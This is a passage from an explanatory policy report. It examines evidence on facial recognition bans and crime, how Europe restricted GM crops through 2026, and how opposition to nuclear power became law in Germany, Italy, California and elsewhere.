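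*Facing the Facts* (Taliaferro, 2025), an undergraduate thesis, compared crime in eight Massachusetts cities and towns that passed bans with crime elsewhere in the state, using 293 municipalities in all. Most types of crime showed no significant change. Property damage rose by about 4.2 incidents a month per 100,000 people, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.7 to a rise of 9.2. The increase is significant only at the 10% level, and because the thesis tested twelve measures of crime, about one of them would be expected to reach that level by chance.

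Taliaferro also compared crime in 14 cities around the country just before and after their bans. Property damage rose in the first three days and fell over 30 days, but vandals seem unlikely to respond to a council vote within three days. The dates are also unreliable, because two tables in the thesis give different dates for some bans. Springfield's differ by more than 11 months.

The Massachusetts comparison is also limited because the state's court-order rule has applied to towns without bans since July 2021, so both groups were under restrictions for much of the study. In addition, public records showed no use of the state's face-search system by four of the eight places before their bans, and a ban can hardly affect crime where police never used the technology.

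Some of the disagreement is only apparent, because police can solve fewer crimes without more crimes taking place. Studies of the bans also have very little data, since there are only about twenty bans. The pandemic and the protests after George Floyd's death changed both crime and policing in the period when most of the bans passed. Minneapolis and Portland, which both passed bans, had some of the largest protests, so if police solved fewer crimes there, the drop could have many causes.

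The bans also probably have little effect on crime. Miami's police used the software heavily, yet its searches contributed to fewer than 50 arrests a year. Those arrests may have mattered a lot to the victims, but they would barely show up in a city's crime figures. The studies don't establish that bans raised crime, but they are too weak to show that bans did no harm.

### Would rules on evidence have been better?

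The best argument for the bans is that they stop accurate tracking before it becomes routine. A council that waits until detectives depend on the technology will face the opposition that New Orleans did. Courts are also unlikely to fix the problem later. Robert Williams could sue because he knew the police had arrested him, but someone whose face a camera has logged at a protest may never find out.

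The best argument against the bans is that rules on evidence would prevent wrongful arrests while still letting detectives use the software to find suspects. Detectives would have to confirm the software's suggestions before arresting anyone. Such rules can also cover a match from a casino or a neighbouring police force, which some bans allow. In many of the known cases, checking where the person had been at the time of the crime would have prevented the wrongful arrest.

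The critics of the bans are probably right about wrongful arrests, provided that somebody enforces the rules. Florence and Jacksonville Beach already had policies that treated matches only as leads, yet their officers are accused of arresting people on little more than a match. Detroit's settlement and the Kentucky ruling are more promising because a judge can act when the police ignore them. The critics' case is much weaker on tracking, and a ban on live recognition makes sense even in a city that allows face searches.

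Virginia's 2022 rules combine the two approaches by barring police from tracking people in real time and from citing a match in a warrant application. But a magistrate who doesn't know about the match can't ask whether it influenced the witness, which is what the magistrate in Williams's case most needed to know.

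## How did Europe come to block genetically modified crops?

The oldest city ban on facial recognition is seven years old, too recent to show whether a restriction can last for decades. Europe's restrictions on GM crops go back more than 25 years and still have a large effect. In 2018 farmers in the European Union planted about 0.1 million hectares of GM crops, compared with more than 70 million in the United States. EU governments stopped approving new GM crops in the late 1990s, and the EU has let farmers grow hardly any since, though it never passed a law banning them.

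### How food scares turned Europeans against GM food

Scientists made the first GM plants in the early 1980s. Green parties and environmental groups questioned their safety, but few other Europeans had heard of the plants. In 1990 the EU began to require a risk assessment and official approval before anyone could sell a GM organism or release it into the environment. Two British supermarket chains introduced a purée made from GM tomatoes in February 1996. The tins were clearly labelled, worked out cheaper than ordinary purée and sold well.

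A month later the British government admitted that beef from cattle with BSE, or mad cow disease, had probably given people a fatal brain disease. Ministers had insisted for years that British beef was safe. BSE had nothing to do with genetic modification, but the crisis made people doubt officials who vouched for their food. It became a trigger event, meaning an accident, scandal or revelation after which opposition or legislation rises sharply.

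The timing was bad for Monsanto, an American company that had modified soya beans to survive its weedkiller. The European Commission, the EU's executive, approved imports of the beans in April 1996, and the first shipments arrived that autumn. American exporters had mixed them with ordinary beans. Many processed foods contain soya, so shoppers couldn't tell which products had the GM kind in them. Unlike the tomato purée, the GM soya gave shoppers no choice and no lower price.

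In February 1997, Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. In *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union*, Gaskell (2000) reports that news coverage moved from cloned animals to eugenics and designer babies within three days. He thinks such images can shape how people see a technology long after they have forgotten the story.

The next scare was about GM food itself. In August 1998 Arpad Pusztai, a biochemist at the Rowett Research Institute in Aberdeen, said on British television that rats fed GM potatoes had grown poorly and had weaker immune systems. The potatoes carried a snowdrop gene for a protein that harms insects, and no company was selling them. His institute suspended him within days and said his data did not support the claim. In February 1999 about twenty scientists publicly defended him, and British newspapers covered the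 affair heavily for weeks.

The Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, reviewed the experiments that June, after the dispute had already caused political damage. It criticised the small number of rats and the differences between their diets, and concluded that the work didn't show whether the potatoes were harmful.

Meanwhile, British supermarkets were removing GM ingredients from their products. Iceland, a small chain whose chief executive belonged to Greenpeace, went first in March 1998, and the big chains had followed by the spring of 1999. Gaskell says they did it more to protect their competitive position than for safety. But shoppers in his focus groups thought the withdrawals confirmed their fears. "We've been eating these unsafe things for years and nobody told us," they said. Monsanto's 1998 European advertising campaign, which cost about $5 million, had little effect.

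### How many Europeans were opposed?

The figures usually quoted show opposition to GM food rising between 1996 and 1999 from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 51% in Britain. They come from the Eurobarometer, a survey the Commission runs in every member state. Gaskell, whose research group designed the 1999 questions on biotechnology, gives the same 1999 figures for France and Greece but 53% for Britain. His British and Belgian figures are identical in every column, so one set may be a misprint.

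None of these percentages is a share of everyone in the survey. Interviewers asked 16,082 people whether GM food was useful, risky, morally acceptable and something to encourage. Yes-or-no answers to four questions can combine in sixteen ways, but only three combinations were common:

- Supporters thought GM food was useful, acceptable and not risky, and wanted to encourage it.
- Risk-tolerant supporters agreed, except that they thought it was risky.
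- Opponents thought it was useless, risky and unacceptable, and did not want to encourage it.

Gaskell calls these three groups the "decided public" and bases his percentages on them alone. He leaves out everyone who skipped a question or gave a rarer combination of answers.

| View of GM food in the EU | Decided public, 1996 | Decided public, 1999 | Whole sample, 1996 | Whole sample, 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
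| Supporters | 31% | 22% | 16% | 10% |
| Risk-tolerant supporters | 30% | 25% | 16% | 11% |
| Opponents | 39% | 53% | 20% | 24% |

As a share of the whole sample, opponents gained only four percentage points, while the two groups of supporters together lost eleven. The jump from 39% to 53% was therefore due more to people who stopped supporting GM food than to new opponents. Some of the people Gaskell left out probably disliked GM food too, but only about a quarter of Europeans gave the full set of hostile answers.

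Europeans objected mainly to eating genetically modified crops, not to biotechnology in general. They still supported genetic tests and medicines made with modified bacteria, and on average they were neutral about the crops themselves.

### The governments that stopped approving crops

The EU approved GM crops one at a time. A company applied in one country, whose authorities assessed the risks. If another country objected, all the governments voted, with larger countries having more votes, and approval needed a qualified majority. If they couldn't agree, the Commission decided.

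In January 1997 the Commission used this power to approve an insect-resistant maize from the Swiss company Novartis, although only one of the fifteen governments, France, supported it. Within weeks Austria and Luxembourg banned the maize under a safeguard clause that let a government suspend an approved product if it had reason to think the product was dangerous. That April, 1.2 million Austrians, about a fifth of the electorate, signed a petition against genetic engineering in food and farming. France and Greece banned some kinds of GM oilseed rape in 1998.

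In June 1999 five governments announced that they would block all new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the food chain. Approval then required 62 of the 87 votes, so any group with 26 could prevent it. The five had 30:

10 (France) + 10 (Italy) + 5 (Greece) + 3 (Denmark) + 2 (Luxembourg) = 30

Seven other governments promised to be extremely cautious about new approvals. The result was a moratorium in practice, though no law imposed it. The science journalist Hellemans dates its start to 1998, the year of the last approvals, while the World Trade Organization (WTO) later chose June 1999.

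Thirty votes could stop the governments from approving a crop, but the Commission could still approve it alone, as it had with the maize. The moratorium therefore also depended on the Commission, which let applications wait rather than approve another crop alone.

Public opinion may help explain which governments joined. Greece, Luxembourg, Denmark and France were among the countries most opposed to GM food in Gaskell's figures, with at least 65% of people who had an opinion opposing it, though Italy was close to the average. But interviewers collected the answers five months after the announcement, in November 1999 according to the abstract of *Biotechnology and the European public* (2000). Some people may therefore have become more worried because their government was.

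### Why the restriction outlasted the moratorium

The EU met the five governments' demands with a directive in 2001 and two regulations in 2003. In May 2004 the Commission approved imports of a GM sweetcorn after another deadlocked vote, ending the moratorium. Yet the new laws made it no easier to get permission to grow GM crops.

The 2001 directive limited approvals to ten years, required companies to monitor their crops for harm and kept a safeguard clause. The 2003 regulations gave the scientific assessment of GM food to the new European Food Safety Authority. They also required a label on food with GM ingredients, including oil so refined that no test could find modified DNA in it. Traces of up to 0.9% of an ingredient were exempt if accidental or unavoidable.

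Most supermarkets avoided GM ingredients rather than put the label on their own products. They may have been too cautious. In countries where shops sold labelled GM food, most shoppers did not actively avoid it, whatever they had told survey interviewers.

The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the WTO in 2003, and its panel ruled largely in their favour in 2006. It found that the moratorium, which had ended by then, had caused "undue delay" in handling applications. It also found that nine bans by six countries broke trade rules because none was based on a proper risk assessment. But the panel did not decide whether GM food was safe, and it did not object to the EU requiring approval before sale.

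The national bans were harder for the EU to defend, but enough member governments supported them to keep them in place. In December 2006, weeks after the ruling became final, ministers rejected a Commission proposal to make Austria lift its bans on two kinds of GM maize. France banned one of the two, Monsanto's MON810, in 2008, and Germany did the same in 2009. The United States could have sought trade sanctions but never imposed any.

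European farmers now grow only one GM crop, MON810, an insect-resistant maize that the EU approved in 1998. Most of it is grown in Spain. A February 2014 vote on another insect-resistant maize shows why other crops did not follow. Nineteen of the 28 governments opposed it, five supported it and four abstained. Nineteen was too few for a qualified majority, so the governments had neither approved nor rejected the crop. The law then favoured approval by the Commission, but the Commission did not approve it.

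In 2015 the EU tried to end these disputes by letting governments opt out. A country can now ban an approved GM crop from its fields for reasons such as land use or farm policy, without having to argue that the crop is dangerous. Seventeen countries and four regions in other countries, including Scotland and Wales, used the new law within months. The Commission hoped governments with an opt-out would stop voting against crops that others wanted to grow, but most kept voting as before.

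The opt-out covers growing GM crops but not importing them. The EU imports around 30 million tonnes of soya beans and soya meal a year, most of it GM, and feeds nearly all of that to animals. Meat, milk and eggs from those animals need no GM label. In this large case of displacement, Europe restricted GM farming at home while paying farmers in Brazil, Argentina and the United States to grow GM crops.

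### What did the EU change in 2026?

Plant breeders can now edit a plant's own DNA at a chosen point without adding genes from another species. In July 2018, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the GM laws covered plants made this way, according to the European Commission. Older methods, which use radiation or chemicals and can cause thousands of random mutations, were exempt because of their long safety record, so a breeder who made one precise change faced stricter rules than one who used them.

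A new law, Regulation 2026/1388, will relax the rules for some of these plants. It covers plants made by editing their own genes or inserting genes from plants they could breed with, and divides them into two categories. According to the European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026), a plant qualifies for category 1 if its changes are limited and could have arisen through conventional breeding. Category 1 plants will be exempt from most of the GM rules, but organic farmers will not be allowed to use them.

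| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment and approval | No, only a check that the plant qualifies | Yes, as for GM crops |
| Label | On seed bags | On seed and food |
| Can a country ban cultivation? | No | Yes |

A plant that tolerates weedkiller or makes a known insecticide cannot be in category 1, however small the edit. Nearly all the GM crops that companies offered Europe in the 1990s had these traits, which were useful to farmers rather than shoppers. Supporters of the law like to mention products such as low-gluten wheat and drought-tolerant maize, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* (2026).

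Parliament and the governments adopted the law on 17 June 2026, and it entered into force on 16 July. But it does not apply until 17 July 2028, so edited plants remain under the old GM rules until then. The Commission must also write the detailed procedures for checking which plants qualify.

The law could still fail in court. Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, announced a challenge on 2 September, as Teraz.sk's *Premiér* (2026) reported. Three weeks later the EU's courts listed Slovakia's case and another brought by a group that includes German organic plant breeders, according to *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*, by the campaign group GMWatch.

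Even if the law survives, the older restriction remains. A crop with a gene from a bacterium, such as MON810, still needs full approval, and any country can still stop farmers from growing it. Europe's restriction on growing GM crops is durable by the test of whether it still limits the technology in practice ten years later.

### How did the United States respond?

The United States decided in 1986 that it needed no new law for genetic engineering. Three federal agencies would apply their existing laws on food, pesticides and plant pests, and judge each product by its properties rather than by how it was made. In 1992 the Food and Drug Administration announced that it would treat most GM foods like any other food. Companies could consult the agency before selling these foods but did not have to. By 1999 about half the soya in American fields was GM.

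Opponents had more success locally. In March 2004 voters in Mendocino County, a wine-growing area north of San Francisco, passed the first county ban on growing GM crops. Hardly anyone there grew them, just as San Francisco's police hardly used facial recognition when the city banned it. Marin County's voters passed a ban that November. On the same day, Butte County's voters rejected one. Many farmers there grew rice and had more reason to care about new seeds.

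The industry then turned to preemption, and more than a dozen states passed laws that stopped cities and counties from regulating seeds. A similar bill failed in California in 2006, so the county bans there survived. On the Hawaiian island of Maui, where Monsanto and other companies bred seed, voters approved a moratorium on GM crops in 2014. A federal appeals court ruled two years later that state and federal law preempted the moratorium.

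Labelling GM food was more popular than banning it. In polls, around nine in ten Americans said they wanted labels. But food and biotechnology companies spent tens of millions of dollars opposing ballot measures to require them, and voters narrowly rejected the measures in California in 2012, Washington State in 2013 and Oregon in 2014.

In May 2014, Vermont's legislature passed a law requiring genetically modified food to be labelled "produced with genetic engineering" from 1 July 2016. Food companies sued, but a judge refused to suspend the law during the case. Vermont has fewer people than San Francisco, but a national food company can't easily label packages separately for one state, so Campbell, General Mills and several others began using the label nationwide.

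Congress overrode Vermont's law within a month of it taking effect. On 29 July 2016 President Barack Obama signed an act that barred states from having their own GM labelling rules and ordered the Department of Agriculture to write national ones. Companies could meet the requirement with words, a symbol or a code that shoppers scan with their phones. The department's rules, which became mandatory in 2022, replaced "genetic engineering" with the less familiar "bioengineered". They also exempted refined oils and sugars with no detectable modified DNA, although EU law requires labels on those oils.

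Without the law that Vermont's campaigners won, Congress would probably not have required any label. But the federal rules were weaker than Vermont's, and states could not set stricter ones.

### Why did Europe and the United States diverge?

Gaskell emphasises that GM food offered shoppers nothing they wanted. People accepted risks from GM medicines because the benefits were obvious, but saw no reason to accept them for soya that only saved farmers trouble. This explains why Europeans treated medicine and food differently, but not why American shoppers, who gained no more from the soya, ate it without much protest. People in the survey also rejected GM food even though the question said it might benefit them by having more protein or keeping longer.

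Distrust of regulators better explains the timing. The political scientist David Vogel argues in *The Politics of Precaution* (2012) that the United States had stricter rules than Europe on many health and environmental risks until about 1990, after which Europe overtook it. He attributes much of this change to a series of European failures, especially BSE, that made voters demand caution and politicians willing to act on that demand. *Why are most Europeans opposed to GMOs?*, a French study by Bonny, supports part of this. It attributes the opposition to food-safety fears, growing distrust of agribusiness and the arrival of GM food in the mid-1990s, according to Times Higher Education's *Getting to the root of European opposition to GMOs* (2003).

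But distrust caused by BSE does not explain which countries were most hostile to GM crops. Britain had by far the most BSE, yet its opposition was average for the EU. Greece had almost none and was the most hostile. Gaskell suggests that an intense national campaign, which led to supermarket boycotts of GM foods, may have reduced support there. Vogel's broader claim is also disputed. Jonathan Wiener and colleagues compared a large sample of risks in *The Reality of Precaution* (2011) and found that neither Europe nor the United States was consistently more cautious.

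Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and politics, argues in *Designs on Nature* (2005) that countries also differ in how they decide whom to believe. American regulators treated GM crops as products to test like any others, so the argument was about measurable harm. People in Britain saw a new process with unknown effects and relied on respected experts to judge it, which made the failure over BSE especially damaging. Her account fits both countries well, but it is hard to test because one could probably describe almost any country's politics to fit what it did.

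Thomas Bernauer pays more attention to who had power. In *Genes, Trade, and Regulation* (2003) he argues that European campaigners split the industry. A few supermarket chains sold much of Europe's food under their own names, so a campaign against one threatened its whole brand, and its rivals had to respond. The chains then had no interest in defending Monsanto. In the United States, farmers, seed companies and food manufacturers mostly stayed on the same side. *Seeds, food and trade wars* also questions whether public opinion led directly to the transatlantic trade dispute, and suggests that interest groups on both sides stirred it up. The American polls fit this view, since nine in ten people wanted labels and didn't get them for two decades.

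Bernauer also argues that the EU's rules favored strict countries, which could ban a crop at home and block approvals for the whole EU. Lenient countries could not force them to accept it. Companies that wanted a single European market therefore had a reason to accept strict common rules. In the United States, one federal decision opened the whole country to a crop, and a state could overrule a county that objected.

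The voting rules explain the restriction's persistence better than its origin. They are only part of the explanation, because the same deadlock has led to opposite results. When governments cannot agree about importing a GM crop, the Commission normally approves it, but when they cannot agree about growing one, the Commission has usually let the application wait. Europe's livestock farmers depend on imported soya and would protest loudly if imports stopped. Few farmers outside Spain have ever grown a GM crop, so few would miss growing one.

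## How did opposition to nuclear power become law?

Opponents kept GM crops out of European fields mainly by blocking approvals. Opponents of nuclear power achieved more in Germany and Italy, which shut down working reactors. The United States never banned nuclear power, but some states set conditions that new plants could not meet, and federal safety rules helped make reactors slow and expensive to build.

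### Germany's long phase-out

In 1973 the state of Baden-Württemberg chose Wyhl, a village near the French border, as the site for a nuclear power plant. Local wine growers feared that steam from its cooling towers would keep the sun off their grapes. When construction began in February 1975, protesters occupied the site. Police removed them after two days, but about 28,000 people came to a demonstration that weekend, and some of them reoccupied the site and stayed for months. A court halted the project in 1977 because the design lacked an extra shell around the reactor vessel. A higher court later allowed construction, but the state never built the plant.

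Wyhl inspired protests elsewhere, but German utilities kept completing reactors until 1989. The protests affected policy more slowly, through party politics. Activists helped found the Greens in 1980, and the party entered the national parliament in 1983. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Social Democrats, who had supported nuclear power in government, also called for a phase-out. The two parties formed a coalition in 1998 and spent nearly two years negotiating with the companies that owned the reactors.

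Their 2002 law banned new commercial reactors and let the existing ones produce another 2,623 terawatt-hours of electricity, counted from the start of 2000. The reactors had been producing roughly 165 terawatt-hours a year, so at that rate the allowance would have lasted 16 years:

2,623 ÷ 165 ≈ 16

Output would fall as the older reactors closed, so people expected the last one to run until about 2022. Companies could transfer part of an old reactor's allowance to a newer one. The companies accepted the deal because it let a typical reactor operate for about 32 years and included a promise that the government would not obstruct its operation in the meantime.

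In late 2010 Angela Merkel's centre-right government extended the lives of Germany's reactors by an average of 12 years, though it kept the ban on new ones. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami cut off the power that cooled the Fukushima plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Merkel suspended the extension within days and ordered the shutdown of the oldest reactors. Two weeks later, voters in Baden-Württemberg gave the Greens enough seats to lead a state government for the first time. On 30 June parliament voted 513–79 to close eight reactors for good and the other nine by fixed dates, the last at the end of 2022.

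France kept its reactors after the Fukushima accident. In Germany, Merkel only had to return to roughly the timetable that the law had set nine years earlier. The reversal was still expensive, because companies had invested in reliance on the 2010 extension of reactor lifetimes, and some had lost allowances from the original deal. The constitutional court ruled in 2016 that they deserved some compensation, and the government agreed in 2021 to pay four of them about €2.4 billion.

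After Russia cut gas supplies to Germany in 2022, the government, which again included the Greens, let the last three reactors run for another three and a half months. They closed on 15 April 2023. Public opinion had turned against the phase-out by then. In a poll for the broadcaster ARD that week, 59% of Germans said closing the reactors was wrong and 34% said it was right. But undoing the phase-out would have required a new law, fresh fuel and owners willing to continue.

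### Italy's two referendums

Italy was one of Europe's nuclear pioneers and built four reactors. In November 1987, eighteen months after Chernobyl, Italians voted on whether to repeal three legal provisions on nuclear power: the government's power to impose a site on an unwilling town, payments to towns that accepted a plant, and the state electricity company's right to take part in nuclear projects abroad. They could not vote directly on closing the reactors, because Italian referendums of this kind can only repeal existing laws. Each repeal won between 72% and 81% of the vote. Politicians treated the results as a verdict on nuclear power itself, and the last two reactors closed in 1990.

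Silvio Berlusconi's government passed laws to bring nuclear power back, and opponents forced another referendum, held in June 2011, three months after Fukushima. Berlusconi had tried to avoid the vote by repealing part of his programme, but a court let it go ahead. The result would count only if more than half of the electorate voted. About 55% did, and 94% of them voted against the programme.

Both votes came soon after a trigger event, so it is hard to tell how Italians would have voted in a calmer year. Italians also gave up less nuclear electricity than the results suggest. Italy has since become one of the largest buyers of power from its neighbours' reactors, according to ABC News' *Italy's parliament paves the way for a return to nuclear energy* (2026). This displacement resembles Europe's imports of GM soya.

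### How California made new reactors wait

In June 1976 Californians voted on Proposition 15, which would have banned new reactors and imposed extra safety requirements on existing ones. The nuclear industry spent millions of dollars opposing it, and about two-thirds of voters rejected it. But the campaign, helped by three General Electric engineers who resigned in protest, had drawn attention to the issue, and the state legislature had passed milder restrictions just before the vote.

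The most important of California's nuclear laws forbids new plants until the state's Energy Commission finds that the federal government has approved a proven way to dispose of high-level waste permanently. The California Public Resources Code's *Section 25524.2* (2019) exempts two reactors at Diablo Canyon and two at San Onofre, which utilities were already building. As with San Francisco's facial recognition ban four decades later, the restriction was easier to pass because it took away little that anyone was using.

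When California passed the law, nobody could be sure it would survive in court. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, only the federal government regulates nuclear safety, so federal law would preempt a state ban on reactors that was based on their danger. Electric utilities sued on this ground and won in the trial court, but lost on appeal.

In *PG & E v. State Energy Comm'n* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld California's moratorium. It reasoned that Congress had left economic questions to the states, including whether they needed more power plants and of what kind. The Court accepted California's explanation that the moratorium's purpose was economic, since nobody could estimate the cost of a plant without knowing how to dispose of its waste. It also found no conflict with federal licensing, because a federal licence permits a utility to build a reactor but does not require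 it to.

The Court accepted California's claim that the law's purpose was economic. Many of the law's supporters were clearly worried about radiation, but the judges declined to look for a hidden motive. The ruling therefore let other states act on fears about safety, as long as they justified their laws on economic grounds.

The law may not have stopped many reactors at first. In 1978 San Diego's electricity company gave up Sundesert, a planned desert plant, after the legislature refused to exempt it. But utilities had also stopped ordering reactors in states without a moratorium. *States in Energy Regulation* (1983) cites a New York Times headline from the week after the ruling, "Little Effect Seen From Reactor Ban".

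The condition has kept the moratorium in force because California cannot meet it alone. Congress ordered the federal government to start collecting spent fuel by 1998 and chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the burial site, but the project stalled. The California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications (2026) notes that the Energy Commission has never made the required finding. Opponents of nuclear power thus benefit from every delay in solving the waste problem. In Nevada, opposition to the burial site came from people who did not want the waste.

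Fourteen states eventually restricted nuclear power, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a think tank that supports new reactors. It says a main reason was the lack of a waste site, along with safety and cost. The table gives examples from the U.S. Department of Energy and from *Nuclear Moratoriums 101* by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby group.

| What must happen before a new plant | State |
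|---|---|
| The legislature repeals the ban | Minnesota |
| The legislature approves the plant | Rhode Island, Vermont |
| Voters approve, among other conditions | Massachusetts |
| A federal waste site exists and voters approve | Oregon |

### How the federal safety rules tightened

Safety rules tend to tighten after each incident and seldom loosen, a pattern known as the regulatory ratchet. In American nuclear power, it started well before the Three Mile Island accident. In 1971, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, a federal court ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission had to examine each plant's environmental effects properly. The commission stopped issuing licences for about a year and a half while it rewrote its procedures. In 1975, a worker looking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to the insulation around the cables. The fire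 disabled many of the safety systems, and regulators wrote new rules on separating and protecting cables.

On 28 March 1979 a valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania stuck open. Operators misread their instruments and cut back the cooling water, and about half the reactor core melted. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over safety regulation in 1975, paused new operating licences for about a year. It then required changes to control rooms, instruments, training and emergency plans at every plant.

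Rules like these were most expensive for half-built plants. Companies often began construction with much of the design unfinished, so a new rule could require them to tear out pipes or cables that workers had just installed. Other workers then had to wait, and the utility kept paying interest on the money it had already spent.

The longer a plant takes to build, the more interest the utility owes. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion evenly over the construction period and borrows all of it. If interest compounds continuously, the total bill is $1 billion × (e^(rT) − 1)/(rT), where r is the interest rate and T is the number of years. The table gives only the interest.

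| Construction time | At 5% interest | At 12% interest |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | $0.17 billion | $0.46 billion |
| 12 years | $0.37 billion | $1.24 billion |

Doubling the construction time at the low interest rate adds $0.20 billion, and raising the rate without the delay adds $0.29 billion. Doing both adds $1.07 billion, more than twice the sum of the separate increases. American utilities' construction times roughly doubled just as interest rates peaked around 1981. Part of a 12% rate only offsets inflation, but the utilities still had to raise the cash.

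In the 1980s the NRC limited its own power to add requirements for existing plants. Under a new rule, it could in most cases impose changes only if the safety benefit was substantial and justified the cost. By then, however, nobody was ordering new plants.

### Did regulation kill American nuclear construction?

Bernard Cohen, a physicist who supported nuclear power, made the best-known case that regulation drove up the cost of plants. In *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990), he calculated that tighter regulation had quadrupled the cost of a plant, after inflation. He wrote that new requirements between the early and late 1970s raised the amount of steel needed for a plant of the same output by 41%, concrete by 27%, piping by 50% and cable by 36%.

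Those materials alone can't explain a fourfold increase. Most of it must have come from labour, redesign and delay, and one then has to divide the blame for the delay between regulators and companies that managed the work badly.

The decline in US reactor orders began before the accident at Three Mile Island. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, four in 1975 and two in 1978. They had cancelled dozens of orders before the accident and later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1974. Regulation could still have contributed to the decline, since the rules were already tightening when orders collapsed.

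In *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981), Charles Komanoff, an energy analyst critical of the industry, found that the cost of building a nuclear plant rose by 142% after inflation between 1971 and 1978, compared with 68% for a coal plant. He agreed with Cohen that safety rules were largely responsible, but thought regulators had a good reason to tighten them. More reactors meant more chances of an accident somewhere, so each reactor had to become safer just to keep the total risk constant.

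*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016), by Jessica Lovering and colleagues, dates the steepest cost increase to the same years. Its figures are in 2010 dollars and exclude interest. For American reactors started between 1967 and 1972 and finished before Three Mile Island, costs rose from $600–900 per kilowatt to $1,800–2,500, or about 23% a year. Reactors still under construction at the time of the accident cost between $1,800 and $11,000 per kilowatt, but average costs rose more slowly, by 5–10% a year. In South Korea, costs fell over several decades, so rising costs are not inevitable. Jonathan Koomey and other critics replied that excluding interest hides the cost of delays, and that nobody outside South Korea's nuclear industry had checked its figures.

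*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2020), by Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues, is the most detailed attempt to separate the causes of rising construction costs. The researchers examined what had changed for each part of a plant. Safety requirements accounted for roughly 30% of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987. More than half of the increase came from "soft" costs such as engineering and supervision rather than equipment or materials. On recent projects, workers installed materials up to 13 times more slowly than industry estimates assumed.

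These categories overlap. The month an engineer spends documenting a weld for an inspector counts as a soft cost, even if a regulation required the work. The 30% is therefore better read as a minimum for regulation's share.

None of these cost studies deals with the simplest reason for the cancellations, which is that utilities turned out not to need the plants. Before the oil crisis of 1973, American electricity use had been growing by about 7% a year, a rate that doubles demand in ten years. Afterwards it grew by about 3%, which adds only a third:

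1.07¹⁰ ≈ 1.97, but 1.03¹⁰ ≈ 1.34

Utilities had ordered reactors to meet demand that never came, so regulation was probably not the only thing that ended American nuclear construction. Weak demand better explains why orders stopped suddenly, because the timing fits and it affected every utility. Regulation better explains why the finished plants cost so much and why few utilities wanted to try again when demand recovered.

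### From a friendly agency to hostile courts and states

*Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), by the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, explains how the rules on nuclear power came to tighten. In the 1950s a small group controlled nuclear policy. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated the industry, and a single committee of Congress, mostly made up of supporters, oversaw the commission. Baumgartner and Jones call this a policy monopoly. It depended on the public seeing the technology as a source of cheap power and progress, and on opponents having nowhere else to get a decision.

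In their account, the monopoly broke down gradually. Some of the commission's own scientists questioned whether emergency cooling systems would work. Local opponents cited these doubts in licensing hearings, which journalists reported, and the technology's image worsened. That encouraged other institutions to seek a role in nuclear policy. Courts reviewed licences, as in the Calvert Cliffs case, and states passed moratoriums. Congress split the commission in 1974, separating promotion from safety, and abolished the friendly committee three years later. Opponents had another chance to win in each new forum, and their wins attracted more attention.

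Baumgartner and Jones tested this by counting congressional hearings and classifying magazine articles as favourable or unfavourable. Coverage had turned mainly negative by the early 1970s, and hearings had spread to many more committees, both well before the accident at Three Mile Island.

The Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island shows how much a change of forum could matter. After Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission required a workable emergency plan for the area around each plant. Suffolk County concluded in 1983 that it could not evacuate the island safely and refused to take part in an emergency plan. The county had no authority over reactor safety, but a plant without an emergency plan could not get a full licence. The utility had spent over $5 billion by 1989, when it agreed to sell the finished reactor to the state for one dollar, and the plant never operated commercially.

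This account explains the loss of political control better than the drop in orders. Utilities placed a record number of orders in 1972 and 1973, after the Calvert Cliffs ruling and during the dispute about cooling systems. If hostile courts and journalists had been enough to deter utilities, orders should have dropped sooner. Opponents seem to have done the most damage once high interest rates made every delay expensive.

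### Why Belgium, Sweden and Italy changed their minds

Belgium passed a law to phase out nuclear power in 2003, when Greens were in government. It limited reactors to 40 years of operation and banned new ones. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the government decided to keep two of the seven reactors, Doel 4 and Tihange 3, until 2035. Parliament repealed the phase-out in May 2025 by 102 votes to 8, but the other five reactors had closed by the end of that year.

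Belgium's government now wants to buy all seven of the country's nuclear reactors from Engie, a French company that wants to leave the business. The government has stopped the closed reactors from being dismantled, and critics fear the purchase will cost taxpayers billions, according to Märkische Oderzeitung's *Atomkraft*. Prime Minister Bart De Wever has prepared laws to force a sale, according to The Brussels Times' *Bart De Wever threatens to force nationalisation of Belgium's nuclear power plants* (2026). The two sides missed their November deadline and are now aiming for 12 December, according to World Nuclear News' *Belgian nuclear power plant negotiations extended* (2026).

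Sweden's restriction began with a referendum in 1980, a year after the Three Mile Island accident. All three options on the ballot involved an eventual phase-out. Parliament then set 2010 as the closing date but never enforced it. Two reactors closed for political reasons, and four more shut between 2015 and 2020 mainly because electricity was cheap. In 2010 parliament allowed companies to replace old reactors at existing sites. A new right-wing government removed the remaining limits on number and location from January 2024, saying that industry and transport would need the electricity as they gave up fossil fuels. It has since offered state loans and guaranteed prices, because legal permission alone had not led anyone to build.

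Italy's parliament voted in 2026 to prepare for a return to nuclear power, despite both referendums. The lower house approved the bill 155–86 in June and the Senate 81–51 in September. ABC News reports that Giorgia Meloni's government cited climate targets, rising demand and energy security after the invasion of Ukraine. In a June survey, about 55% of Italians supported new types of reactor, and support was highest among people too young to remember Chernobyl. The law gives the government 12 months to write rules for nuclear plants but does not authorise any, as Pagella Politica's *Che cosa prevede la nuova legge sul nucleare approvata al Senato* (2026) points out.

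### American states lift their moratoriums

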